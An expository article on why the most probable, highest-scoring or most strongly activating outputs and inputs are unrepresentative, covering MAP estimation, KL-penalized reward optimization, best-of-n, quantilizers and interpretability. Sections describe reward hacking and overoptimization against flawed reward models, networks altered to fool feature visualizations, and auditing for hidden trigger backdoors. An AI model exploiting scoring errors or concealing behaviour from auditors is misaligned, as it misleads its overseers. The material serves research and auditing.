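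These distances measure how well a structure represents the model's distribution, not how well it matches the real molecule. *SeqFold* describes work from 2005 in which the same three researchers found that the centroid of the cluster nearest to the known structure was a much better prediction than the most probable structure. But choosing that cluster requires knowing the structure in advance. *Computing the Partition Function for Kinetically Trapped RNA Secondary Structures* cites fairer benchmarks, in which predictions based on the probabilities of individual pairs also came closer to known structures than the minimum-energy structure did.

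Carvalho and Lawrence extended centroids to other problems with many discrete unknowns. Brown University's announcement, *Brown mathematicians prove new way to build a better estimate* (2008), credits them with four theorems on the method's advantages. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* connects a weighted version to the usual measures of accuracy for predicted pairs. If missing a real pair is γ times as bad as predicting a false one, a pair is worth including once its probability exceeds 1/(1 + γ), unless it conflicts with a better one. Raising γ from 1 to 4 lowers this threshold from 50% to 20%.

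### Why samplers spend their time away from the mode

When the unknowns are continuous, statisticians mostly want averages over the posterior, such as the expected value of a parameter. As with the Gaussian shell, the region around the mode usually has too little volume in high dimensions to affect these averages.

A sampling algorithm such as Metropolis–Hastings can visit the mode. Suppose the sampler starts at the centre of a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian and proposes steps of length 1 in random directions. The first proposed step must lead outward, and the sampler accepts it with probability e^(−1/2), or 61%. From any position, a proposed step increases the squared distance from the centre by 1 on average. The acceptance rule rejects some of the outward steps, and the two effects balance at a squared distance of about 100, where the shell lies.

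Carpenter's Stan case study includes a cautionary example from Michael Betancourt, another statistician who works on Stan. Physicists sometimes use one average data set to represent a whole population. They call it an "Asimov data set", after an Isaac Asimov story in which a single voter represents the entire electorate. Carpenter thinks the technique is easy to misuse because no individual is average.

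Stan users disagree about how much the idea of the typical set adds. Carpenter presents the typical set as the reason sampling works, since almost all draws fall in it and averages over it are close to averages over the whole posterior. A contributor to the forum thread *Concentration of measure and typical sets* sees little point in pursuing the analytic results. This contributor cares about the broad consequence that the area around the mode is a "terrible characterization" of a high-dimensional distribution.

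The formal definition of the typical set also fits posteriors badly, because it applies to long sequences of independent draws, while the parameters of a statistical model usually depend on one another. Carpenter notes that the smallest set holding most of the probability would serve equally well. That set includes the mode, but a draw almost never lands where the two sets differ.

Sampling does not need to exclude the mode to be accurate. A sampler that visited the mode once in 10,000 draws would barely change most averages. Replacing all the draws with the mode can cause large errors, depending on which quantity is being averaged. In the 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, the mode gives the correct average for each coordinate, which is 0, but it also gives 0 for the squared distance from the centre, which averages 100.

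### A gap in the usual justification

Textbooks often defend the MAP estimate of a continuous quantity as follows. Suppose an estimate counts as correct if it is within a small distance of the truth and worthless otherwise. The best estimate is then the centre of the small interval, or ball, that holds the most posterior probability. As the allowed distance shrinks to zero, this estimate is supposed to approach the mode.

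*Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2016) gives a posterior for which the maximum a posteriori estimate is not a limit of Bayes estimates. The density has a sharp peak of height 1 at zero and infinitely many plateaus at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The plateau at n has height 1 − 1/2ⁿ and a width of about 1/2ⁿ, so the plateaus become taller and narrower but are never as tall as the peak.

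The mode is zero, but the density falls off steeply on both sides of it. An interval of width 1/16 holds 5.2% of the probability if centred on the peak and 5.8% if it covers the plateau at 4. As the interval narrows, the position that holds the most probability moves to more and more distant plateaus, so the estimates diverge to infinity instead of approaching zero.

Bassett and Deride also proved that the textbook argument holds if, for some density level, the region above that level has positive volume and does not extend to infinity. Their counterexample fails this condition because, for every level below 1, there are plateaus above that level arbitrarily far out. Posteriors with a single peak meet the condition, so the argument holds for many common models. But its scoring rule still gives no credit for a near miss, which is hard to defend for a quantity such as pixel brightness.

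### Pereyra's defence of the mode

Pereyra (2016), in *Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models*, offers a better justification for posteriors whose negative log-density φ is convex, or bowl-shaped. Statisticians call these posteriors log-concave. They are common in imaging, where the unknown x is a whole image and finding the lowest point of φ is practical even with more than a million unknowns. If the true image is x and the estimate is u, Pereyra's loss is

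D(u, x) = φ(u) − φ(x) − ∇φ(x)·(u − x)

This is the amount by which φ(u) exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from x. For a standard Gaussian, it is half the squared distance between u and x.

The best estimate minimizes the loss averaged over the posterior. In that average, only φ(u) − u·E[∇φ(x)] depends on u. Since ∇φ(x) times the density equals minus the gradient of the density, and the density vanishes far from the mode, E[∇φ(x)] is zero. That leaves φ(u), which is lowest at the mode, so the mode is the best estimate. Swapping the two arguments of D makes the posterior mean the best estimate. Burger and Lucka had reached a similar result for a narrower class of models in *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors* (2014).

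The proof counters the objection that the MAP estimate minimizes no sensible loss, but it provides less independent support than it may seem, because the loss is derived from the posterior itself and can even change with the data. Pereyra acknowledges that this is controversial and replies that people may reasonably choose how to summarize a posterior after seeing it. The mode also depends on the coordinates used to describe the unknowns, so using this argument requires a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

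Pereyra tested the idea by adding noise to a picture from *The Flintstones*, using a prior that favours images made from few strong patterns. The noisy picture had a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.6 decibels. The MAP estimate raised this to 19.8, cutting the noise power by about 40%, while the posterior mean raised it only to 17.7. Pereyra chose this example to highlight the difference. The two estimates were nearly the same in another example, a radio image of a galaxy.

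The result for the cartoon is surprising because the posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error if the model is right. Probably the prior describes the picture badly and the mode happens to compensate by removing more of the weak patterns. This is a good reason to use the mode to clean up such pictures, but not to treat it as a summary of the posterior.

A good estimate need not be representative. For a Gaussian, the mode minimizes both versions of Pereyra's loss, yet it lies far from nearly all the samples. Hard constraints on x can shift the best estimate away from the mode, and the theorem's argument fails for posteriors with heavy tails. The theorem also does not cover distributions over texts, which have no gradient.

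### When the data make the posterior narrow

With enough data, the choice of estimate often stops mattering. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads, every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, and 90% of the tosses come up heads.

| Tosses | Posterior mode | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.010 |

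After 1,000 tosses, the mode, the mean and almost any sample from the posterior give nearly the same predictions. Similarly, *Some Results on Tighter Bayesian Lower Bounds on the Mean-Square Error* (2019) proves that in a model with one unknown parameter, as observations accumulate, the MAP estimate behaves like the maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and converges to the true value.

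If the posterior is narrow, using the mode is harmless even though the mode is still atypical. With 100 unknowns and a Gaussian posterior, samples lie about ten standard deviations from the mode, but if the standard deviations are very small, that distance may not affect any decision. For the posterior to narrow as the problem grows, the data have to grow faster than the number of unknowns. In RNA folding, each additional base adds new possible pairs, so a longer molecule does not make the posterior narrower.

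## Reward-maximizing outputs

Developers often choose a model's outputs by reward instead of probability. The reward is a number, usually from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people will prefer. The highest-scoring output can be as unusual as the most probable one, for three reasons. Very high scores may be rare among the model's outputs, which is the typical-set argument applied to reward. A search for high scores may also reach outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Even among outputs that resemble the training data, choosing the highest score favours those that the reward model overrates.

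Only the rarity of reward-maximizing outputs is related to typical sets. A rare output may be fully as good as its score indicates, but unreliable scores and overrating lead to outputs that are worse than their scores indicate.

### Why high rewards can be rare

Suppose each head in a sequence of fair coin tosses earns one point. All sequences of a given length are equally probable, but only the all-heads sequence has the highest score. Even moderately high scores become rare as the sequence gets longer. The chance of at least 60% heads is 38% for 10 tosses, 2.8% for 100 and about one in 7 billion for 1,000.

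Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved a similar result for outputs in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. If the reward is a sum of small contributions along the text, the probability of an unusual average reward shrinks exponentially with length. But many rewards are not such sums. For example, if a model gets one point for a correct final answer and usually answers correctly, most of its outputs have the highest possible reward, however long they are.

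### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers who train a model to earn high rewards usually penalize it for moving away from the reference model p, which is the model before this training. The trained model q should then maximize

E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average over outputs y drawn from q, r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), measures how far q has moved from p. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

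The solution, which Tan and colleagues took as their starting point, is

q\*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β[log q\*(y) − log p(y) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(q‖q\*)

Only the second term depends on q, and it is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best q is q\*.

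The ratio of two outputs' probabilities under q\* is their ratio under p times e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). As β falls to zero, any difference in reward eventually outweighs any difference in probability under p, so all the probability moves to the highest-scoring output. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities under p. Actual training can still reduce the variety of outputs, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

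Suppose 90% of a model's replies are ordinary and have reward 1, nearly all the rest are good and have reward 2, and one in a million is odd and has reward 5.

| β | Ordinary reply | Good reply | Odd reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 0.5, training mostly replaces ordinary replies with good ones. Halving β to 0.25 makes the odd reply the most common, which is harmful if its high reward is a mistake.

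Searching for the mode is a special case of this optimization in which the reward is the reference model's own log-probability. The optimum is then the power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β.

With a moderate β, the trained model has a typical set of its own. Suppose the reference model is the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and each tail earns one point. At β = 0.455, the factor e^(1/β) is 9, which makes heads and tails equally likely, so the optimum is a fair coin. In 100 tosses, the reference coin usually gives about 10 tails and the trained coin about 50, while the highest-scoring series has 100 and so is typical of neither coin. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that if a model draws its tokens independently and the reward adds up over tokens, the optimum also draws its tokens independently, with adjusted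 probabilities.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n needs no training. It draws n outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. To find how far this moves the distribution, let u be the fraction of the model's outputs that score no higher than the one returned. If each output is rare and no two have the same reward, all n samples fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so u has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Before selection the density was 1, so the KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹). Since log u averages −1/n, this comes to

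log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 the divergence is 5.9 nats, however long the outputs are.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is very accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice. If no output has a probability above one in 10 million, the error for n = 100 is below 0.002 nats.

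Best-of-n can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n, because the output has to appear among the n samples. In the example with the odd reply, best-of-100 would return that reply at most once in 10,000 attempts, while training with β = 0.25 would produce it more than half the time.

In theory, best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum become alike for long outputs. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues proved this for independent tokens, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended it to tokens that depend on earlier ones. But the number of samples must grow exponentially with length. Turning the 90% coin into a fair one for 100 tosses requires a KL divergence of 51 nats, which corresponds to about 10²² samples. The proofs also show only that the divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimum approaches zero, so the total divergence between them can still be large.

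### Selection favours scoring errors

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 1,000 scores is about 4.6 on average. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the highest-scoring output has a true quality of about 2.3. The best of the 1,000 outputs has a true quality of about 3.2, but it can't be identified from the scores.

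This is the winner's curse, known from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. It can occur even with ordinary outputs and an unbiased reward model. In this example, the average quality of the chosen output is 1.1 with 10 samples and keeps rising with more, but the score rises twice as much as the quality does.

The outcome can be much worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the remaining outputs falls back to that of unselected ones. If the errors instead have a thin enough tail,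 as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

If quality is still standard normal but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, outputs that score above 10 have an average quality of about 0.3, and those that score above 100 average about 0.03. When the error is also standard normal, outputs that score above 10 have an average quality of about 5.1. In the heavy-tailed case, a large error nearly always causes a score above 10, because quality alone is extremely unlikely to produce one.

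A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. If one output in a billion scores above 1,000, raising the share of such outputs to one in 1,000 adds about 1 to the average reward, while the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.013 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. These models need not be any better than the reference model, because their outputs are nearly all the same as its outputs. However, other models also do well on the objective, and training may produce one of those instead.

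The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. Producing the best sequence they found in 1% of outputs would give a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original language model, roughly the same as taking the best of 1.7 million samples, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

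If the error depends on quality, light tails do not guarantee that higher scores bring higher quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model scores outputs exactly if their quality is above 1 or below −1, but gives mediocre ones a normal error with a variance of 4. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre outputs. The paper states that average quality approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre outputs, but the paper is right that quality stops improving while scores keep rising.

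### When more samples make the output worse

Researchers usually measure this in language models by using one reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges. They train a second reward model to imitate it and select outputs by the second model's scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced this test in 2022, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. In the 2022 paper, the gold score both rose and declined at a smaller divergence with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning.

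*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses when best-of-n causes such a decline. This depends on how true quality changes with an output's rank by score. Suppose quality rises linearly from 0 to 0.95 across the lowest-scoring 95% of outputs, then falls linearly to 0 at the top. Average quality is 0.48 with one sample, peaks at 0.72 with six, and drops to 0.19 with 100. A flaw confined to the top 5% of outputs can therefore make best-of-n with a large n worse than taking a single sample.

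If quality rises and then falls as the score increases, as it does here, average quality has at most one peak as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad, because quality that rises and falls several times along the ranking can produce several peaks in the average.

They propose relying less on the highest score. Soft best-of-n chooses among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr). At λ = 0 the rewards have no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Their HedgeTune algorithm finds the λ or n at which average true quality stops rising. When they corrupted the top 5% of scores for 60,000 replies to one prompt, the best λ raised true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. HedgeTune requires true scores for a calibration set, so someone must be able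 to judge quality more reliably than the reward model, at least for a limited number of outputs.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues found a milder effect on average in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (November 2026). They tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot. At each step the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored them for progress and safety. The researchers added three kinds of error to this simulator, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects. The table shows averages over 60 tasks.

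| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One movement, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, simulator with errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection with a faulty simulator was still slightly safer than no selection, but it lost most of the possible improvement. In some tasks, drawing more samples made the results worse. With a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, safe completion in one group of human-safety tasks fell from 82% with 30 samples to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect strongly, and each percentage is based on 50 attempts.

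Rejecting every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. When the positions were noisy, the number of chosen movements that looked safe but were not rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Soft selection raised safe completion by about four percentage points under two of the three kinds of error and by about one point under the third.

### Quantilizers

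A quantilizer chooses at random from the best fraction of options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizing her paper, explains that the method starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. A 0.1-quantilizer then draws a random action from the top 10%.

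Restricting the choice to the top 10% of actions limits the harm from errors in the utility function, because it makes each action at most ten times as likely as before. If harm is measured as a number that is never negative, the expected harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary action, whatever the utility function leaves out. If one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a disaster, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000 choices. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on expected harm.

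Best-of-10 also makes any output at most ten times as likely, so a quantilizer's advantage over best-of-n is small. Quantilizing does not remove the winner's curse either. In the example with normal errors, a random output from the top 0.1% scores 4.8 on average but has an average true quality of 2.4, about the same as the best of 1,000. A method that can make disasters ten times as likely is also safe only if disasters are very rare in the starting distribution.

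MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit on harm also weakens with repeated use. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and these factors multiply, so over ten choices it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing a language model over whole replies is therefore much safer than quantilizing over each token.

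### Scoring every one-word answer

It is infeasible to score every possible text, but practical to score every one-token answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

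The reward models' rankings differed even between models from the same developer. One scored "LOVE" highest and also ranked "wonder" and "hope" highly, while another scored "freedom" highest. The first model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the second gave its lowest mainly to fragments of code.

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with the choices of visitors to a website that shows pairs of Wikipedia topics. Judging by the rank correlations, two reward models put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time on average, while a reward model agreed with the visitors about 65% of the time. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. The visitors are not a representative sample of people, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

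Some biases appeared in many of the models:

- **Word frequency:** Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, this held for two models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst".
- **Framing:** The ranking for the "worst" thing was not simply the ranking for the "best" thing in reverse. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions.
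- **Identity groups:** The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 topics, while the reward models' average ranking was about 6,600th. Words for gay people were among the lowest-scoring tokens in one model. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe replies that reward models learn to reject.

Christian and colleagues also looked at the most probable tokens of fine-tuned language models, which were mostly common words such as "The" and "A". These results are not directly comparable with the reward rankings, because the probability of "The" as a first token is the total probability of every reply that begins with it, while the reward model scored each token as a whole reply. They add that a different prompt might have made the two lists more alike.

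Even for complete one-word replies, the highest-scoring answer need not be common after training. One reward model scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "love" at 4.34. If the reference model produced "love" 1,000 times as often as "LOVE", the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.1 would still produce "love" over 100 times as often. The two would be equally common only at a β of about 0.03.

Longer high-scoring answers are even less like ordinary text. Christian and colleagues searched for them by repeatedly swapping tokens, a method similar to searching for images that maximize a neuron's activity. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" scored 9.7 and included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A model trained with a KL penalty would be unlikely to write this answer. The reward model probably saw few replies like it in training, so the result illustrates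 how a search can find high scores outside the training data.

Extreme scores are good evidence of what a reward model rewards, and they can expose faults that random samples would miss. They do not show how often a trained model's outputs have those faults, which also depends on the reference model, the penalty and the length of training. The low scores for identity groups could matter because these words appear in many ordinary replies. An auditor could check whether training makes the words less common by sampling replies to the same prompts before and after it.

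## The inputs that activate a neuron or feature most strongly

Interpretability researchers study what the parts of a neural network do. They usually try to learn what a neuron or feature responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. These inputs can be unrepresentative of the ones that activate it less strongly.

### Neurons and features

A neuron, the smallest unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In many image networks, a group of neurons called a channel applies the same weights at every position in the image. Researchers often treat a channel as one unit and average its activations.

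Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations x from inside a model as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here b and the v's are fixed lists of numbers, and each f is zero or positive and depends on the input. Each term in the sum is a feature, with direction v and activation f. Training penalizes large values of f, so most of them are zero for any given input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

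### Synthesized inputs and top examples

One of the two ways researchers find extreme inputs is feature visualization, which creates a new image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. On its own, this method produces images that look like noise, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural-looking ones.

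The other way is to run a large dataset through the network, rank the inputs by activation and look for a common theme among the top few. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their features with examples from the top 20 texts. A second language model often writes the description. According to *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a 2023 study gave this model the five most activating texts, while a later one used 10 to 20.

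The typical-set argument applies to neurons and features only by analogy, because the extremes are among a network's inputs instead of its outputs, and an activation is not a probability. Inputs with very high activations can be rare and unlike the others, just as the replies a reward model scores highest can be.

Even a simple unit can activate far more strongly on some inputs than on ordinary ones. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and each weight is 1/100. Its activation then also follows a standard normal distribution, so it is usually between −2 and 2. The highest activation among 50,000 random inputs is about 4.2. But if every input equals 1, the activation is 100. This point is no further from the origin than ordinary samples, so limiting the size of the inputs would not rule it out.

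### Predicting activations from extreme images

In 2020, feature visualization was popular, but there was little evidence that it helped people predict what a unit inside a network would respond to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

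With synthetic reference images, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With natural photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. When they saw only one strongly activating reference, they chose correctly 73% of the time with natural images and 65% with synthetic ones.

Borowski and colleagues wanted participants to do as well as possible, so they took the two test photographs from those with the highest and lowest activations. The results therefore show that extreme images help people recognize other extreme images, but not whether people could predict a unit's activation on an ordinary photograph. Borowski and colleagues also mention a related criticism, that synthetic images may miss something that reaches only 70% of a unit's maximum activation.

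### How networks process synthetic images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked whether a network processes synthetic images the same way it processes photographs. They used units in the network's last layer, each of which stands for one class, such as cats. At each earlier layer, they compared the activations from a synthetic cat image with those from cat photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the average for two photographs from the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs from different classes.

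Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to zero, meaning that the synthetic cat was about as similar to a cat photograph as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is good evidence that the synthetic image does not explain how the network recognizes real cats. The image may still correctly show what activates the last unit most strongly, since the network could reach the same result through different computations. The experiment covered one visualization method and one network.

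A developer could also make visualizations misleading on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a network that detected whether an input was a photograph or a synthetic image and changed the network's behaviour accordingly. They could then make the visualizations show any image they chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

In another method, Geirhos and colleagues relied on the fact that synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. They added components that stayed inactive at any activation a photograph could produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. They do not know whether anyone would do this in practice, but they conclude that an outside auditor should not rely on feature visualizations. They add that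 the top examples from a dataset can be manipulated too.

They also proved that a function's maximum and minimum reveal little about its values elsewhere. Suppose two units each take the brightness of two pixels, a and b, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first computes 0.9a + 0.1b and the second computes 0.1a + 0.9b. Both units have their lowest activation, 0, when both pixels are black, and their highest, 1, when both are white. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

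In general, someone who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them cannot guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than the midpoint of those two activations. The theorem covers neural networks and several simpler kinds of function. It concerns the worst case, so many real units may be easier to predict. A set of dataset examples also gives more information than two points. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

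### Synthesized text

Text is harder to synthesize than images, because tokens cannot change by small amounts. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text whose activations align with a given direction, such as a sparse autoencoder feature. Its reward is the highest similarity between that direction and the activations the text produces in the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B.

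For each feature held out of training, the model wrote eight texts. At least one text activated the feature in 89% of cases, and in 30% the activation was higher than any found in a corpus. Yet another language model described the features less well from these texts than from corpus texts. As in the 2020 experiment with images, the stronger examples were less informative. One possible reason is that the synthesized texts were less varied.

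Synthesized texts were more useful for finding things that a corpus might not contain. In one test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A judge model read eight texts and had to pick the right concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time when the texts were synthesized and 61.4% of the time when they were the best matches from a corpus of 10 million tokens.

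They also trained small add-ons that made the model produce certain words after a hidden trigger such as "Norway". For the direction that detects the trigger, 69% of the synthesized texts named the trigger, compared with 49% of the corpus texts. However, these figures use whichever of the direction's two possible signs worked better, and an auditor who did not know the trigger could not make that choice. Across both signs, 35% of the synthesized texts named the trigger. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of them did.

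Examining extreme inputs is therefore a promising way for an auditor to search for rare hidden behaviour, but it does not show how often ordinary inputs would cause that behaviour.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from the inputs that activate it most. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and a standard set of 50,000 test images. They set the activation of one channel at a time to zero and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of prediction error, on each image. The channel's impact I on an image is the average of these two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total. The share of its effect that comes from the top images is then

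share = Σ |I| over the top images / Σ |I| over all images

The table gives the average over all channels. The last column divides the share of the effect by the share of images.

| Images with the highest activation | Share of all images | Share of the effect | Effect per image, relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 |
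| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 |

Each top image matters more than an ordinary one, but there are too few top images to account for much of the effect. Similarly, the biased coin is more likely to produce all heads than any other single series, but all heads is only one series. Oikarinen and Weng discuss one labelling method that uses only the top 15 images and another that uses the top 100.

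The top tenth of the images accounts for almost a third of a neuron's impact, so Oikarinen and Weng go too far when they describe that impact as spread "quite evenly" across all inputs. The result also depends on using zero as the replacement value. If a channel is moderately active on nearly every image, setting it to zero disturbs the network on all of them, even if the channel hardly distinguishes one image from another. Replacing each activation with the channel's average might give the top images a larger share of the impact.

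A neuron can also respond to different concepts at lower activations. One neuron in the last group of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals. Someone who labelled it from its top images would call it a snow neuron and miss its response to dog-like animals. Another neuron responded mostly to birds, but to different types of bird at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, with weights fitted to its activations across all images instead of only the highest activations.

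### A bias that the top images did not show

Middle activations can reveal a fault that the top ones don't. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training images, they placed squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so that position was a clue to shape.

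O'Mahony and colleagues then ranked images by the activation of the output neuron for squares. The top six were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. They also drew six images at random from around the point where the activation changes from positive to negative. Three of these were non-squares on the left, where the network had learned to expect squares. The other three were squares, and only one of them was on the left.

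An auditor who checked only the top images and the network's accuracy would have missed the bias. On a test set where position was unrelated to shape, networks with this amount of bias were slightly more accurate than those trained without it.

Twelve images are a small demonstration, and O'Mahony and colleagues knew what to look for because they had created the bias themselves. But they also used mid-range images to retrain classifiers on two standard tests for such shortcuts, one with photographs of celebrities and one with birds. They report that this made the classifiers rely less on misleading clues.

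### Current practice with language models

Some researchers now sample across the whole range of activations. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for checking descriptions of 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9b, a Google language model. For each feature, they divided the activating texts into four equal groups by strength and drew five texts from each, so the people checking the descriptions could see weak activations as well as strong ones. Three language models had described each feature, but only one had received these 20 texts. The other two descriptions came from a public database and were based on different inputs.

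Other papers still rely on the highest activations. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores how interpretable features are by giving GPT-4o only the texts that activate each feature most. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, removes rarely active features and then explains only the 200 with the highest average activation.

Puri and colleagues cite earlier work which found that top examples lead to concise descriptions that miss part of what a feature responds to, while random activating examples lead to descriptions that cover more. But sampling from every activation level can make descriptions too broad, according to van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

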